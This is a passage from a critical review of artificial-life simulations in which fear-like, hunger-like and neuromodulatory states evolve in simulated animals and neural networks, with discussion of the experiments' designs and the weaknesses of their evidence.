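In the earlier version, more than 80 per cent of the animals died by crashing into pitfalls, while predators in the ordinary setting ate only about 1 per cent of prey. Yet the animals evolved attraction to pitfalls, and many lineages evolved fear of predators. The two percentages are not a fair measure of danger, since predators may have caught so few prey because the prey avoided them. Even so, death counts are a poor way to predict what selection will favour, because an animal that has several children beside a pitfall and then falls in leaves more descendants than one that starves in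 safety. In the current version, pitfall damage is not lethal, and fear of pitfalls did not evolve there either.

Each inherited weight gives an animal a tendency to approach or avoid a certain kind of object, and selection acts on all the consequences of that tendency. An animal near a pitfall risks damage but finds more to eat. An animal near a predator risks being eaten, may be driven towards food, and uses energy if the predator chases it. The evolved weight reflects the total of these effects, so a negative predator weight means that avoiding predators was beneficial overall, but it does not show which effects made the difference.

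The fourth of the five conditions for an etiological function requires this information, since a negative weight could spread because predators ate fewer of the prey that had it, or because the areas away from predators contained more food. It is also unclear why positive weights spread in seeds 2 and 4. A liking for predators can't have spread by helping prey avoid being eaten, so it spread for some other reason or by chance.

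Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunting by predators was important for the evolution of fear. Their experiments support this, but pitfalls differ from predators in several ways at once. They don't move, the current ones don't kill, and food builds up around them. Making food near pitfalls disappear after a while would show whether stationary threats can produce fear when food doesn't build up around them. Setting an evolved weight to zero, a test that would also suit Ackley and Littman's agents, would help too. If predators ate more of the altered prey but those prey found just as much food, that would be much stronger evidence that the weight's function is to protect prey from predators.

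### How much five runs can show

All the animals alive at the end of a run share ancestors, so thousands of them may have inherited a negative weight from a single mutation. As evidence of whether selection favours fear, each run is therefore closer to one observation than to thousands. Fear evolved in three of five runs, which is about what one would expect by chance if positive and negative weights were equally likely. The food weight in the 2024 simulation was positive in all five runs, which is much stronger evidence of selection. The 2025 paper also lacks the earlier work's random-walk control, which would have shown what values of w_pred appear without selection. The evidence that selection shaped the predator weight comes from comparisons between worlds, where larger mouths made fear stronger, and from how the weight changed as predators ate the prey.

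Kanagawa and Doya also kept only the runs in which both species survived, which was 5 of 13 in the setting with the most food. This selection will tend to favor moderate weights, because very greedy predators or very fearless prey can cause a collapse, though it could be defended as necessary for studying evolution over hundreds of generations. If the share of excluded runs differs between settings, some of the apparent effect of food supply may come from the selection. Reporting the weights in the excluded runs up to extinction would help separate the effect of food supply from that of selection.

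The prey did not have to evolve the ability to recognise predators, because their sensors report predators as a separate category and the reward function has a weight reserved for them. Evolution only had to set the size and sign of that weight. Similarly, the evolved signals of Sequeira and colleagues were built from statistics that the researchers had supplied. The design of the sensors also limits which fears can evolve. They face forward, so a predator approaching from behind causes no penalty, and Kanagawa and Doya acknowledge that this made visual fear less effective. They suggest giving the animals a sense of smell, since mice fear the odour of predators.

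Forward-facing sensors also make the predator weight hard to interpret. The penalty depends on seeing the predator, so an animal can escape it by turning its back, whether it then runs away or stays in danger. Selection would work against animals that only look away, provided predators catch them often enough, but the reward itself does not distinguish between the two responses. Similarly, a positive predator weight need not make an animal reckless, because an animal that likes to keep a predator in view can see it coming. Defining fear as a negative weight leaves out both possibilities.

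That definition also groups very different animals together. A weight of −0.1 reduces an animal's reward by at most 0.01 per step, while a weight of −20 reduces it by up to 2, yet both count as negative. Kanagawa and Doya acknowledge the limits of the word and call these rewards "fear-like" in their abstract. Their plots show the size of the weights as well as the sign, so readers can apply a stricter standard.

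Other laboratories have reason to check the details. The 2024 study appeared in the proceedings of an artificial life conference, but OIST's *Annual Report FY2025 Doya Unit* (2026), from the Okinawa institute where both researchers work, lists the fear study only as a conference talk. The 2024 paper contains some small errors. Its formula for births lacks a minus sign, and it gives the energy lost to poison as 0.4 in one place and 0.6 in another. The printed rate of food growth can't be right either, because it adds one item every 50 steps, while 130 agents that each need at least one item per 1,000 steps would eat one about every 8 steps. Kanagawa and Doya have released the code for the 2024 simulation, which would show the settings they used.

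## When hunger-like and fear-like states pay off

The prey in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation inherit a reward and have to learn how to act on it. An inherited state can also affect behaviour directly, without reward or learning, for instance by making food more attractive to an animal whose energy is low. Testing whether such a state is useful requires comparing animals with and without it in the same world. Scheutz and Sloman (2001), in *Affect and Agent Control*, make this kind of comparison by adding one small feature to a simple agent's design, then letting agents with and without it compete for food and reproduce. They then change the world slightly and run the competition again.

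### Belief-like and desire-like states

Scheutz and Sloman wanted a definition of "affective" that would also fit an insect's hunger or fear, so they didn't base it on human examples. They call an internal state *belief-like* if the agent tends to change it when it doesn't match the world, and *desire-like* if the agent tends to change the world instead. An *affective control state* is a desire-like state that starts, evaluates or regulates behaviour.

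Suppose an agent's energy is 30 and its target is 100. Its reading of 30 is belief-like because it changes whenever the energy does, while the target stays at 100. If the gap of 70 makes the agent more likely to seek food, the agent has a simple form of hunger. A record of how often food has turned up is belief-like while the agent is updating it, but it becomes part of an affective state when the agent uses it to decide how hungry to get before searching.

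This definition depends only on causal role, so an engineer could build an affective control state directly, without evolving it. Scheutz also regards emotion as a cluster concept, meaning one without necessary and sufficient conditions, so he would presumably reject the requirement of an evolutionary history. But many of these states have one anyway, because his method lets them evolve.

### SimWorld

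Scheutz ran most of these experiments in SimWorld, which *The Evolution of Simple Affective States in Multi-Agent Environments* (2001) describes in detail. Food and water appear at random on a flat surface and vanish after a while. Agents use up both constantly, and faster when they move. They die if they run out of either or bump into an obstacle or another agent, though a reflex makes them veer away from most things they touch. An agent that lives long enough has up to four offspring, depending on its energy, and uses some of that energy to produce them. Fitness is implicit because nobody scores the agents.

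An agent moves in the direction given by a sum:

movement = g_food F_food + g_water F_water + g_obstacle F_obstacle + g_agent F_agent

Each F is the sum of arrows pointing to all objects of one kind within range. Nearer objects have longer arrows, with a length of 0.1 at distance 10 and 0.2 at distance 5. Each g is a *gain*, which sets how strongly that kind of object attracts the agent, or repels it if the gain is negative.

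A small neural network sets the gains. It has four input units, four hidden units and four output units, one of each for every kind of object. The food input receives the agent's energy level and the water input its water level. The other two receive a pulse whenever the agent is about to hit an obstacle or another agent. Each gain is then

g = b + c × activation of the output unit

where b is a fixed base value and c a scaling factor. Everything depends on the weight between the hidden unit and the output unit. In *basic agents* this weight is zero, so the gain never moves from b and the agent always reacts to the same surroundings in the same way. In *extended agents* it isn't zero, and the hidden unit can turn the attraction up or down.

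Take an agent with base gains of 20 for both food and water. Food lies at distance 10 to the north and water at distance 5 to the south. The food pulls with a strength of 2 and the water with a strength of 4, so a basic agent goes south, even if it is starving. If low energy raises an extended agent's food gain to 50, the food pulls with a strength of 5 and the agent goes north.

Agents don't learn, and their weights stay the same for life. At a birth, the program may move a weight up or down by a fixed step, with equal probability. Scheutz calls this mechanism "Lamarckian" because it changes the weight itself and not a gene that codes for it, but the word is misleading, since an agent passes on nothing it acquired in life. Scheutz chose this method to control which parts of the design varied, and defends it by arguing that ordinary genetic mutation could produce the same changes. A child's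 weight resembles its parent's, which is enough to meet the inheritance condition. A bigger limitation, shared with the prey simulation, is that evolution only set the sign and strength of existing links.

### Hunger

Scheutz and Sloman's experiments used a simpler version of this world, with food but no water, and with lethal objects, half of them moving and half stationary. Reactive agents had a constant attraction to food. Affective agents' attraction to food grew as their energy fell, so they tended to avoid food when full. The table gives the average number of agents alive after 10,000 steps, over ten runs that each began with five agents of the same kind.

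| Lethal objects | Reactive, alone | Affective, alone | Reactive, in mixed groups | Affective, in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6 | 19.2 | 0 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 11.9 | 17.2 | 1.6 | 14.5 |
| 60 | 7.5 | 13.0 | 0 | 15.1 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

Reactive agents could survive in most of these worlds alone, but they died out in nearly all of them when they had to share with another kind of agent. Scheutz insists on mixed populations because how two kinds of agent do separately doesn't show how they will do together.

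Scheutz and Sloman then let the weight linking energy to food attraction evolve from random positive and negative values. After about 40 generations, agents that used the link had survived in half of the runs without lethal objects, in two of ten runs with 60, and in none with 80 or more, where newborns with a bad weight died immediately. The average weight was positive in all fifteen surviving groups, so low energy made food more attractive. Such a consistent result would be very unlikely if selection favored neither sign.

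Another version of the experiment started with reactive agents only, and each of their offspring had a 25 per cent chance of being an affective agent with a random weight. The affective agents took over, but this is weaker evidence that hunger helped than it looks. Scheutz and Sloman describe no mutation from affective back to reactive, and if the change went only one way, the reactive share would fall to about one in 100,000 after 40 generations even if hunger made no difference. They say the result also holds at 5 per cent, where mutation alone would leave about an eighth of the agents reactive. The evolved weights, again positive on average, are better evidence.

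### Fear and anger

For the next experiment, Scheutz put 20 agents that already had hunger and thirst into SimWorld with 30 obstacles. The weights for obstacles and for other agents started at zero and could mutate. A run lasted 100,000 cycles, or 400 to 500 generations. In 8 of 20 runs some agents were still alive at the end, and these are their average weights:

| Survivors | Weight for obstacles | Weight for other agents | Scheutz's label |
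|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.41 | fear of agents |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.31 | anger at obstacles |
| 7 | 0.00 | −0.01 | none |
| 12 | −0.43 | 0.68 | fear of obstacles, anger at agents |
| 13 | −0.09 | 0.16 | none |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.51 | anger at agents |
| 18 | 0.11 | −0.61 | fear of agents |
| 23 | −0.56 | −0.79 | fear of both |

Scheutz uses the names hunger and thirst because these states start from sensors inside the body and track a shortage, which is what people usually mean by a drive. Fear and anger start from the collision alarm. One near miss hardly matters, but several in a short time build up activation in the hidden unit, which fades if no more follow. Scheutz considers this build-up and decay typical of emotions, along with the way the state switches on automatically and changes behaviour generally. A negative weight makes the agent keep away from whatever it nearly hit, hence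 "fear", while a positive weight makes it press on towards the object, which Scheutz thinks could be called aggressive. He applies the names only to weights of about 0.5 or more, positive or negative, but warns that such a cut-off is highly problematic and that it may be better to speak of degrees of influence.

The evidence that selection produced these states is much weaker than it is for hunger. The weight for other agents is negative in four groups and positive in four, and the weight for obstacles is just as evenly split. The size of the weights is also weak evidence. With steps of 0.05, as in the hunger experiment, and a one-in-three chance of a step at each birth, chance alone would move a weight more than 0.4 from zero about half the time over 400 generations, and half of the weights in the table received a label.

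Scheutz also points out that the more strongly agents avoided one another, the more of them survived (a correlation of 0.79), while attraction to obstacles had a correlation of −0.97 with survival. Both results fit the idea that fear spreads agents out and saves them from collisions, but each figure rests on only three or four groups. He notes that basic agents without mutation had survivors in about one run in 20, compared with 8 in 20 here. But the groups that did better started with hunger and thirst, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fear and anger. Comparing them with agents that had hunger and thirst but no further mutation would have isolated it.

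A decade later, Scheutz reviewed this work in *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents* and wrote that the 2001 experiment showed that fear-like but not anger-like states are likely to evolve. However, the table in the original paper has three cases of anger.

### Starting from nothing, and reading another agent's fear

In *The Evolution of Affective States and Social Control* (2002), Scheutz asked whether fear could evolve before hunger and thirst were in place. The simulation had 20 basic agents and 40 obstacles, and all four weights could mutate. Hunger evolved most often. Thirst was less common, probably because water was easy to find. In about a third of the cases, agents evolved fear of both obstacles and other agents, and these runs tended to end with large populations. In the other cases, agents evolved mixtures of fear and anger.

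Scheutz also let the hidden units influence one another, so that fear could, say, suppress hunger. The value of this extra machinery depended on how large the mutations were:

| Size of each mutation | Runs with survivors, four weights only | Runs with survivors, linked hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| 0.5 | 15 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Large random changes do more harm than good when there are more weights to tune. The richer agents were not clearly better at finding food and water, and Scheutz could not always name the states they evolved.

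In the same study, he gave some agents the ability to perceive how frightened another agent was. Ordinary agents always backed away when they nearly collided, but these agents did so only if their own fear exceeded the other's by at least a margin Δ. With Δ = 0.2, an agent with a fear of 0.6 retreats from one with 0.3 but stays put against one with 0.5, and can gain a piece of food by doing so. In mixed groups, agents with a margin of up to 0.2 did significantly better than ordinary ones. At 0.5 the advantage was gone, and groups of only such agents did worse, because two of them would stand facing each other, losing energy, until the food disappeared or one died.

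Groups made up only of agents that could read fear did only as well as groups of ordinary agents, so Scheutz's results don't support his conclusion that expressing emotions increases the fitness of the whole species. The benefit appeared when the two kinds of agent met, so it probably came at the expense of the agents that always gave way.

### Motivations in simulated foragers

In 2001 a Russian group tested a related idea with a different kind of agent. Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev, in *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, put 200 agents on a line of 900 cells where patches of grass grew. An agent could rest, move, jump, eat or mate, and saw only its own cell and the two beside it. Its network had two special inputs, one for the motivation to eat and one for the motivation to mate:

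M_eat = (R₀ − R) / R₀, or 0 if R is above R₀

M_mate = R / R₁, or 1 if R is above R₁

Here R is the agent's energy, R₀ is its ideal level and R₁ is half of that. An agent at a fifth of its ideal energy has a motivation of 0.8 to eat and 0.4 to mate. The designers wrote these formulas, but evolution shaped how the two inputs affected behaviour. At first the inputs had no effect, but the agents started with useful instincts to eat grass, to try to mate with any neighbour and to jump away when they had neighbours on both sides.

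Burtsev and colleagues ran the same evolution with the two motivation inputs switched off. Where grass was very scarce, both populations died out. With ten times as much grass, only the population with motivations survived. After another tenfold increase, both survived, but the one with motivations was larger.

Both populations evolved to rest when nothing was in sight. Agents without motivations tried to mate with every neighbour they saw, however little energy they had, while agents with motivations stopped trying when their energy was low. This restraint probably explains the difference between the populations, because each attempt used 20 times as much energy as a step of rest, and producing a child took as much energy from its parents as five patches of grass provide. The published curves are examples, and Burtsev and colleagues don't say how many runs they represent. It is also unclear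 how much the form of the motivations mattered, because the unmotivated agents had no information about their own energy, and a plain energy reading might have worked as well as the two formulas.

### Hunger and fear in simulated fish

In SimWorld, hunger and fear add up, and both can influence an agent at once. *Effects of the Emotion System on Adaptive Behavior* (Giske et al., 2013), by a group of biologists in Bergen, describes a model in which the two compete. The model simulates small fish that live in open water and at each step can only move up a level, move down a level or stay. Light is stronger near the surface, which makes food easier to find and the fish easier to see. The mechanism follows the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who describes emotions as processes in "survival circuits".

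Each of the fish's senses produces a response

response = (P/y)^x / (1 + (P/y)^x)

where P is the strength of what the fish perceives and x and y are two inherited genes. If P equals y, the response is 0.5. If P is twice y, it is 0.67 for a fish with x = 1 and 0.89 for one with x = 3. Food and an empty stomach feed hunger, while light, predators and a lack of company feed fear. Four more genes shift the balance between hunger and fear as the fish grows. Whichever is stronger takes over the whole animal. A hungry fish seeks food, avoids other fish as competitors and ignores light. A frightened fish avoids light, seeks other fish for safety and ignores food.

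Unlike the penalty in the prey simulation, this fear changes what the animal attends to and reverses the value of company. It is therefore closer to the coordinating program that Cosmides and Tooby describe, although it controls only vertical movement.

In *Oceans of emotions*, Giske, Eliassen and Jørgensen (2013) evolved simulated fish from a first generation with random genes. The fish do not remember the past or plan ahead. Each acts on whichever of its two feelings is stronger at the moment. Even so, the evolved populations behaved much like those in models that calculate the best strategy, going deep by day and rising in the evening. Giske and colleagues consider the narrowing of attention the most important reason this works.

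The clearest sign that selection adjusted the fear is that it differs between the sexes. When a school of predators attacked late in life, almost all females became afraid, swam down and survived. Most males stayed hungry and kept feeding, and many died. Each surviving female lays eggs in proportion to her weight and mates with the largest of three males she meets, so a male has much more to gain from extra growth. A male as fearful as a female would have lived longer but probably left fewer descendants.

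How much fear evolves can be hard to predict. In *The emotion system promotes diversity and evolvability* (2014), Giske, Eliassen and colleagues evolved 30 populations of simulated fish in each of four versions of an environment for 20,000 generations. In three of the versions, separate populations arrived at similar body weights, death rates and depths but different amounts of fear. In the same environment, fish in one population reacted strongly to light and predators and were often afraid, while fish in another reacted weakly and were rarely afraid. A fish can avoid danger by being easily frightened or by having other settings that keep it out of dangerous places. So the protection fear gives doesn't explain why a population has a particular amount of it. That amount depends partly on the accidental order in which mutations arose.

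Giske and colleagues suggest that the emotion system evolved in real animals because it makes individuals robust and populations adaptable. However, all of their simulated fish had this system, so they could not test whether it outperforms something simpler. Their results show only that hunger and fear are enough for sensible behaviour in this world.

### Rivals and costs

In Scheutz and Sloman's hunger experiment with rival agents, hunger helped only when agents could reproduce. Without reproduction, when agents were judged by how long they lived or how many were left at the end, reactive agents almost always did slightly better. Agents that ignored food while full were more spread out, so their young didn't have to compete with a crowd as soon as they were born.

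In the simulation where agents needed only food, evolved hunger did not make them live longer. On the etiological account, a trait's function is the effect it was selected for, so the function of hunger here may be to keep agents apart when they are full, and only secondarily to get them fed. The name "hunger" fits the state's causal role better than its selected effect. When agents needed water as well as food, those with affective states outperformed the others even without reproduction. An agent that always goes to the nearest resource can die of thirst if it is surrounded by food.

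Scarcity also removed the advantage. The gap between the two kinds of agent narrowed as Scheutz and Sloman reduced the food, since waiting to get hungry is a bad policy when there is little to eat. At half the usual supply, no agents survived in crowded worlds. In the 2002 study, agents with about two-thirds of the usual supply typically survived only in worlds with fewer than 20 obstacles.

There is little evidence that anger helps, even from a direct comparison. Scheutz (2004), in *How to Determine the Utility of Emotions*, compared foragers whose readiness to fight rose each time they touched another agent with foragers without this mechanism. He varied how strongly the agents were drawn to water and to one another and counted survivors after 10,000 cycles, averaged over 40 runs. The angry agents had the highest peak number of survivors, but the difference was only marginally significant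 (p < 0.09). It was also measured at the best of many settings, where a chance result is most likely.

The same paper argues for dividing an agent's performance by the resources needed to run it. Suppose 15 planners survive, each using 10 units of resources, and 12 affective agents survive, each using 6. More planners survive, but the affective agents score 2 per unit and the planners 1.5. Scheutz reports that, once he counted the resources used for planning, agents with simple emotional control did much better than agents that planned routes in several foraging and survival tasks, in worlds with little or no structure to plan around. This is a plausible reason why elaborate planners are rare in nature. But as he acknowledges in the later review, most of these studies used a single figure for an agent's resource use instead of working out how much each part uses, so the size of the advantage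 depends on a number the experimenter chose.

Agents with hunger-like and fear-like states did worse than agents with a simpler rule. When two agents wanted the same food, agents using this rule decided whether to give way based on a tally of their past wins and losses. In Scheutz's experiments, more of them survived than any other kind, including agents with a fixed tendency to be anxious or to seek conflict. Signalling fear or intentions also helped less once agents could cheat, because every truthful strategy then did worse.

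The results from the tally agents suggest that the successful states all gave an agent information it would otherwise not have used. Hunger gave an agent access to its energy level, which reactive agents ignored, and the motivations in Burtsev and colleagues' model did the same for agents that were otherwise blind to it. The states helped where that information changed what was best to do: when an agent had more than one need, when mating or crowding carried a heavy penalty, and when there was enough food for waiting to be safe. With a single need and no offspring to crowd, always going for the nearest food did as well or slightly better. In a contest over food, a record of past wins and losses was more informative than a general tendency to be afraid.

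## Evolved neuromodulation

The agents in SimWorld can get hungry but can't learn, so hunger affects their behavior only while it lasts. In animals, chemicals such as dopamine also change how easily the connections between neurons strengthen or weaken, and so how much the animal learns from what is happening. Several research groups have evolved networks with signals that do something similar.

Experiments on evolved neuromodulation use *neuroevolution*, which designs neural networks by selection. A genome lists the strengths of a network's connections, and sometimes which neurons the network has. A program copies the genomes of the best-performing networks with random changes. If a network has *plasticity*, its connections also change during its life, following a rule that offspring can inherit.

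In the prey simulation, Kanagawa and Doya wrote the learning algorithm and let evolution set the reward function. In most of the work below, evolution sets the learning rule instead, and the agent may have no reward function. The amount of food the agent finds is just another input to its network, which comes to treat food as good only if selection has shaped it to do so.

### A rule for when to learn

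The networks that Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues (2008) evolved, in *Evolutionary Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity in Dynamic, Reward-based Scenarios*, have two kinds of neuron. *Standard neurons* pass activity on to other neurons. *Modulatory neurons* don't activate their targets, but control how strongly the connections into those targets change. Two equations describe the change in one connection:

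δ = η (A × o_pre × o_post + B × o_pre + C × o_post + D)

Δw = tanh(m / 2) × δ

- o_pre and o_post are the outputs of the sending and receiving neurons, each between −1 and 1.
- A is the weight on the two outputs multiplied together. This is the *Hebbian* term, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, and with a positive A and η it strengthens connections between neurons that are active together.
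- B and C are the weights on each neuron's output alone, and D is a constant that applies even when both neurons are silent.
- η is the learning rate.
- m is the total signal that the receiving neuron gets from modulatory neurons. The function tanh turns m/2 into a number between −1 and 1.
- Δw is the resulting change in the connection's strength.

Suppose η = 0.5, A = 1, B = C = 0 and D = −0.1, and the two neurons have outputs of 0.8 and 0.5. Then δ = 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.15. With a low modulatory signal of m = 0.2, tanh(0.1) is about 0.1 and the connection strengthens by 0.015. With a high signal of m = 4, tanh(2) is about 0.96 and the connection strengthens by 0.145, nearly ten times as much from the same activity. At m = 0 the connection does not change, and at m = −4 it weakens by 0.145.

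Evolution can find rules that people would be unlikely to write. In one successful network, A, B and D were all 0, C was −0.38 and η was −94.6, so δ was about 36 times the output of the receiving neuron and didn't depend on the sending neuron. With m fixed at 1, an output of 0.1 would change every incoming connection by about 1.7, in a network whose starting weights lie between −10 and 10. A rule this strong would constantly overwrite what the network had learned unless the modulatory signal stayed near zero most of the time, and the modulatory neurons presumably kept it there.

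### Finding the reward in a T-maze

Soltoggio and colleagues tested these networks in a simulated T-maze. An agent walks up a corridor, turns left or right, collects the reward at the end of the arm, and returns home. One arm has a reward of 1.0 and the other 0.2. Each agent makes 100 trips, and after about 50 of them the large reward moves, so the agent has to forget what it learned and explore again. The highest possible average total is 98.8 rather than 100, because even a perfect agent loses an average of 0.4 by guessing at the start and 0.8 when it discovers the move. A harder maze has two junctions in a row and four ends, and agents there make 200 trips.

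Evolution set the starting weights, the number and kind of neurons, and the five parameters of the plasticity rule. The experiment compared networks with fixed weights, networks with plasticity but m always equal to 1, and networks that could use modulatory neurons freely, with 50 runs of each.

Networks with plasticity did far better than those with fixed weights. A fixed network can in principle remember where the reward is through activity that circulates in loops, but evolution rarely found such solutions. Adding modulatory neurons helped only slightly in the single maze but considerably in the double maze, where networks with modulation came close to the maximum of 195.2. An agent in the double maze has to remember a sequence of turns and the matching turns home, so learning that continues at the wrong moment can do more damage.

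Two further tests examined what the modulatory neurons did. In the first, evolution continued for another thousand generations in which mutations could delete neurons but not add them. Modulatory neurons disappeared where modulation had no effect, but networks kept two on average where it did. Random deletion was the same in both cases, so selection must have removed networks that lost useful modulatory neurons. This is good evidence for the fourth of the five conditions, that a trait is present because of what it does.

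In the second test, the researchers disabled modulation in networks that had evolved with it. The agents still walked along corridors and turned at junctions without crashing more often, but most could turn in only one direction, and none could learn where the large reward was. They did worse than agents whose networks had evolved without modulation. This shows that disabling a part of a network exaggerates how much it adds, because the rest of the network has evolved to depend on it. Soltoggio and colleagues conclude that modulatory neurons made good solutions easier to evolve, though plain plasticity could also produce them.

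### Bees that avoid risk

Soltoggio and colleagues took their four-term plasticity rule from an earlier study of simulated bumblebees. In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) evolved bees that fly over a field of blue and yellow flowers and land 100 times. Each bee's fitness is the nectar it collects. One colour always gives 0.7 microlitres, and the other gives 1 microlitre in a fifth of its flowers and nothing in the rest. The colours swap roles at a random point in the middle of each bee's life. The genome includes on/off genes that can make learning in one part of the network depend on activity in another, a simple form of neuromodulation.

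Only five of ten runs produced bees that learned. In all five, the weights for flower colours came to change only when the part of the network that reports nectar was active, that is, on landing. The evolved rules had high learning rates, around 0.8. Their core is close to

new expectation = old expectation + 0.8 × (nectar found − old expectation)

The researchers then tested these bees on two kinds of flower with the same average amount of nectar. Blue flowers always gave 0.5 microlitres, while yellow flowers gave 1 microlitre half the time and nothing otherwise. The bees strongly preferred blue, as real bumblebees do in similar experiments. Economists usually explain such *risk aversion* by assuming that each extra unit of reward is worth less than the one before, but the simulated bees did not have this assumption built in.

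The learning rule explains the preference. Suppose a bee expects 0.5 from both colours and lands on an empty yellow flower. Its expectation for yellow falls to 0.1, so it goes back to blue, where it always gets the 0.5 it expects. While it avoids yellow flowers, it doesn't find out that they are better than 0.1. If it happens to try one and finds 1 microlitre, its expectation rises to 0.82, and it prefers yellow only until the next empty flower. Niv and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about how the bee chooses, a simplified version of this rule leads to risk aversion at any learning rate above zero, and that the aversion increases with the learning rate.

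They also evolved bees in a world where both flower colours gave a constant amount, 0.8 or 0.3 microlitres. These bees still avoided variable flowers on first encountering them. Selection can't have favoured avoiding risk in a world without any, so the caution was a by-product of fast learning. On the etiological account it has no function of its own, although an observer could easily mistake it for something like anxiety.

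Another effect resembles a change of mood. After a disappointing flower, the rule tended to lower a bee's expectation of the other colour too in three of the five successful runs, and to raise it in the other two. Since both versions evolved, there is little sign that selection favoured lowering both expectations.

### Which environments favour plasticity

The bees' environment and the T-maze both changed during the agents' lifetimes. Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2023) examined how much change is needed in *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms*. An agent receives food made of several ingredients, some good and some poisonous, and has to predict its value. The ingredients' values occasionally switch between two sets. An ingredient worth 1 might drop to 0.5 if the sets are similar, and drops to −1 if they are opposites. Evolution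 sets the learning rate and the form of the plasticity rule.

The evolved learning rate rose with the difference between the two sets and fell as information about the food became less reliable. When the sets were similar and the information was unreliable, it fell to about zero. Those agents kept their innate weights, which were the average of the two sets, because learning from misleading information would have made their predictions worse. The best learning rate was low when switches were rare, rose as they became more common, and fell again when the world changed too quickly for an agent to catch up.

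In agents that also had to move around and find their food, the learning rate again rose with the difference between the sets, but it did not clearly rise at low rates of change. Giannakakis and colleagues think this could be due to sparse data or short lifetimes. A changing world also doesn't always require plasticity. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks with frozen weights evolved to perform as well on a changing control task as networks with a fixed plasticity rule.

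### From learning by reward to learning without it

In all of these experiments, the agents learn from the amount of reward they receive. Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Breaching the Bottleneck*, argue that this single number carries very little information about what went wrong. They point out that rats can learn the layout of a maze before they find any reward in it. They propose that evolution first produced learning from reward, which is slow but works for many tasks, and then gradually added other information that made learning faster.

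In a simple test task, an agent starts in the middle of a plane and has ten steps to approach a target, which is always placed at a distance of 1. Its reward at the end is 1 minus the remaining distance. The agent's view of the plane is rotated by an angle that differs from one life to the next, so it can't inherit a fixed way of turning what it sees into movement. But it can work out the angle by moving. If it moves right and the target seems to move down, its view must be rotated by 90 degrees. An agent that can use this information needs no reward to learn how to reach the target.

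Agents in the first generation had a standard reinforcement learning algorithm whose learning rate started at zero. Mutations could raise this rate and add modulatory connections, which change other connections based on activity in the network. The network did not receive reward as an input, so these connections had no access to it. Each agent had 50 attempts at each of 64 rotations, and its fitness was its average reward.

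The researchers describe four phases in one of their five runs, and the other runs were similar:

1. At generation 3, agents began to learn from reward.
2. At generation 5, modulation began to help, but agents could not learn through modulation alone.
3. From about generation 10, agents could learn a little with reward learning switched off, and the share of learning that depended on reward shrank.
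4. From about generation 100, performance levelled off and reward learning made almost no difference. By the end of the run its learning rate was zero.

The final agents scored above 0.9 within five attempts and reached their best performance after ten. An agent using only the standard algorithm needed more than 3,000. The comparison favours the evolved agents, which had 1,500 generations to adapt to this one kind of task, but Arnold and colleagues intend it to show how many more attempts a general-purpose algorithm needs. When they ran evolution with modulation alone, fitness stayed around zero. Evolution therefore needed learning from reward to get started, even though the final agents no longer used it.

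The experimental design strongly favoured this change. Half of the mutations to modulatory connections were *guided*, meaning that a separate optimisation adjusted them to reproduce what the parent had learned, and to do so sooner. This is closer to Bailey's inheritance of acquired changes than to random mutation, and the researchers call it biologically implausible. They also kept reward out of the modulatory connections, so any learning that modulation took over had to work without reward. The experiment shows that selection can keep and extend such learning when suitable variants are common, but not that random mutations would supply them.

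An inborn way of learning made an inherited reward signal unnecessary here, as inborn behaviour did in Ackley and Littman's world. Reward still determined which agents had offspring, but nothing inside the final agents used it. Selection can therefore remove an agent's internal signal of whether things are going well while the agent keeps getting better at its task.

### Changing sensitivity instead of connections

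Neuromodulation can also change how neurons respond without changing their connections. Claret, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) evolved networks of this kind in *Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection*. Each network had to perform five logical tasks with the same connections. Two of these tasks were AND, in which the network should respond only if both of two signals are present, and OR, in which it should respond if either is.

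A calm animal might run only if it both hears a rustle and sees a shadow, while a frightened one runs at either, as in Cosmides and Tooby's example of the fear of being stalked. In the networks of Claret and colleagues, four numbers named after dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine produce such shifts. Three of them change how strongly neurons respond and how much input they need, and the fourth can reverse the output. Evolution set how sensitive each neuron was to the first three.

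When the researchers gave the network the same modulation levels for all five tasks, no run succeeded. Even with modulation that varied by task, evolution never solved all five together when every neuron had a standard S-shaped response, because it kept failing at XOR, where the network should respond only when exactly one of two signals is present. Using a wave-shaped response for XOR and the S-shaped one for the rest solved all five in each of 30 runs, usually within about 14 generations. Using the wave-shaped response for every task worked as well, so the networks didn't need to switch between the two on these tasks. The S-shaped response can also solve all five tasks, since gradient descent, a standard training method, found weights that did so.

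The researchers chose the modulator levels for each task by hand, and they say the biological names have no physiological meaning. The network evolved a sensitivity to something like fear, but nothing in it detects when fear would be appropriate.

### How close this comes to emotion

According to *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), neuromodulators in the brain adjust how excitable neurons are, how readily connections change and which circuits work together, so one set of wiring can serve different purposes. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) assigns them partly separate roles. Dopamine neurons signal the difference between expected and actual reward, which controls plasticity, although recent work has found more variety among these signals than a single number could express. Noradrenaline signals arousal and novelty and shifts the balance between familiar strategies and new ones. Acetylcholine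 affects attention and the timing of plasticity. *Bridging Brains and Machines* describes serotonin as both opposing and complementing dopamine in learning from reward.

Each of the evolved networks has only part of this:

| Networks | What the signal changes | What controls the signal | Whether it marks events as good or bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soltoggio and colleagues | learning | modulatory neurons in the network | unknown |
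| Niv and colleagues | learning, on or off | landing on a flower | no, but the learning it permits depends on whether the flower was better or worse than expected |
| Arnold and colleagues | learning | activity in the network, without reward | no |
| Claret and colleagues | sensitivity of neurons | the experimenters | no |

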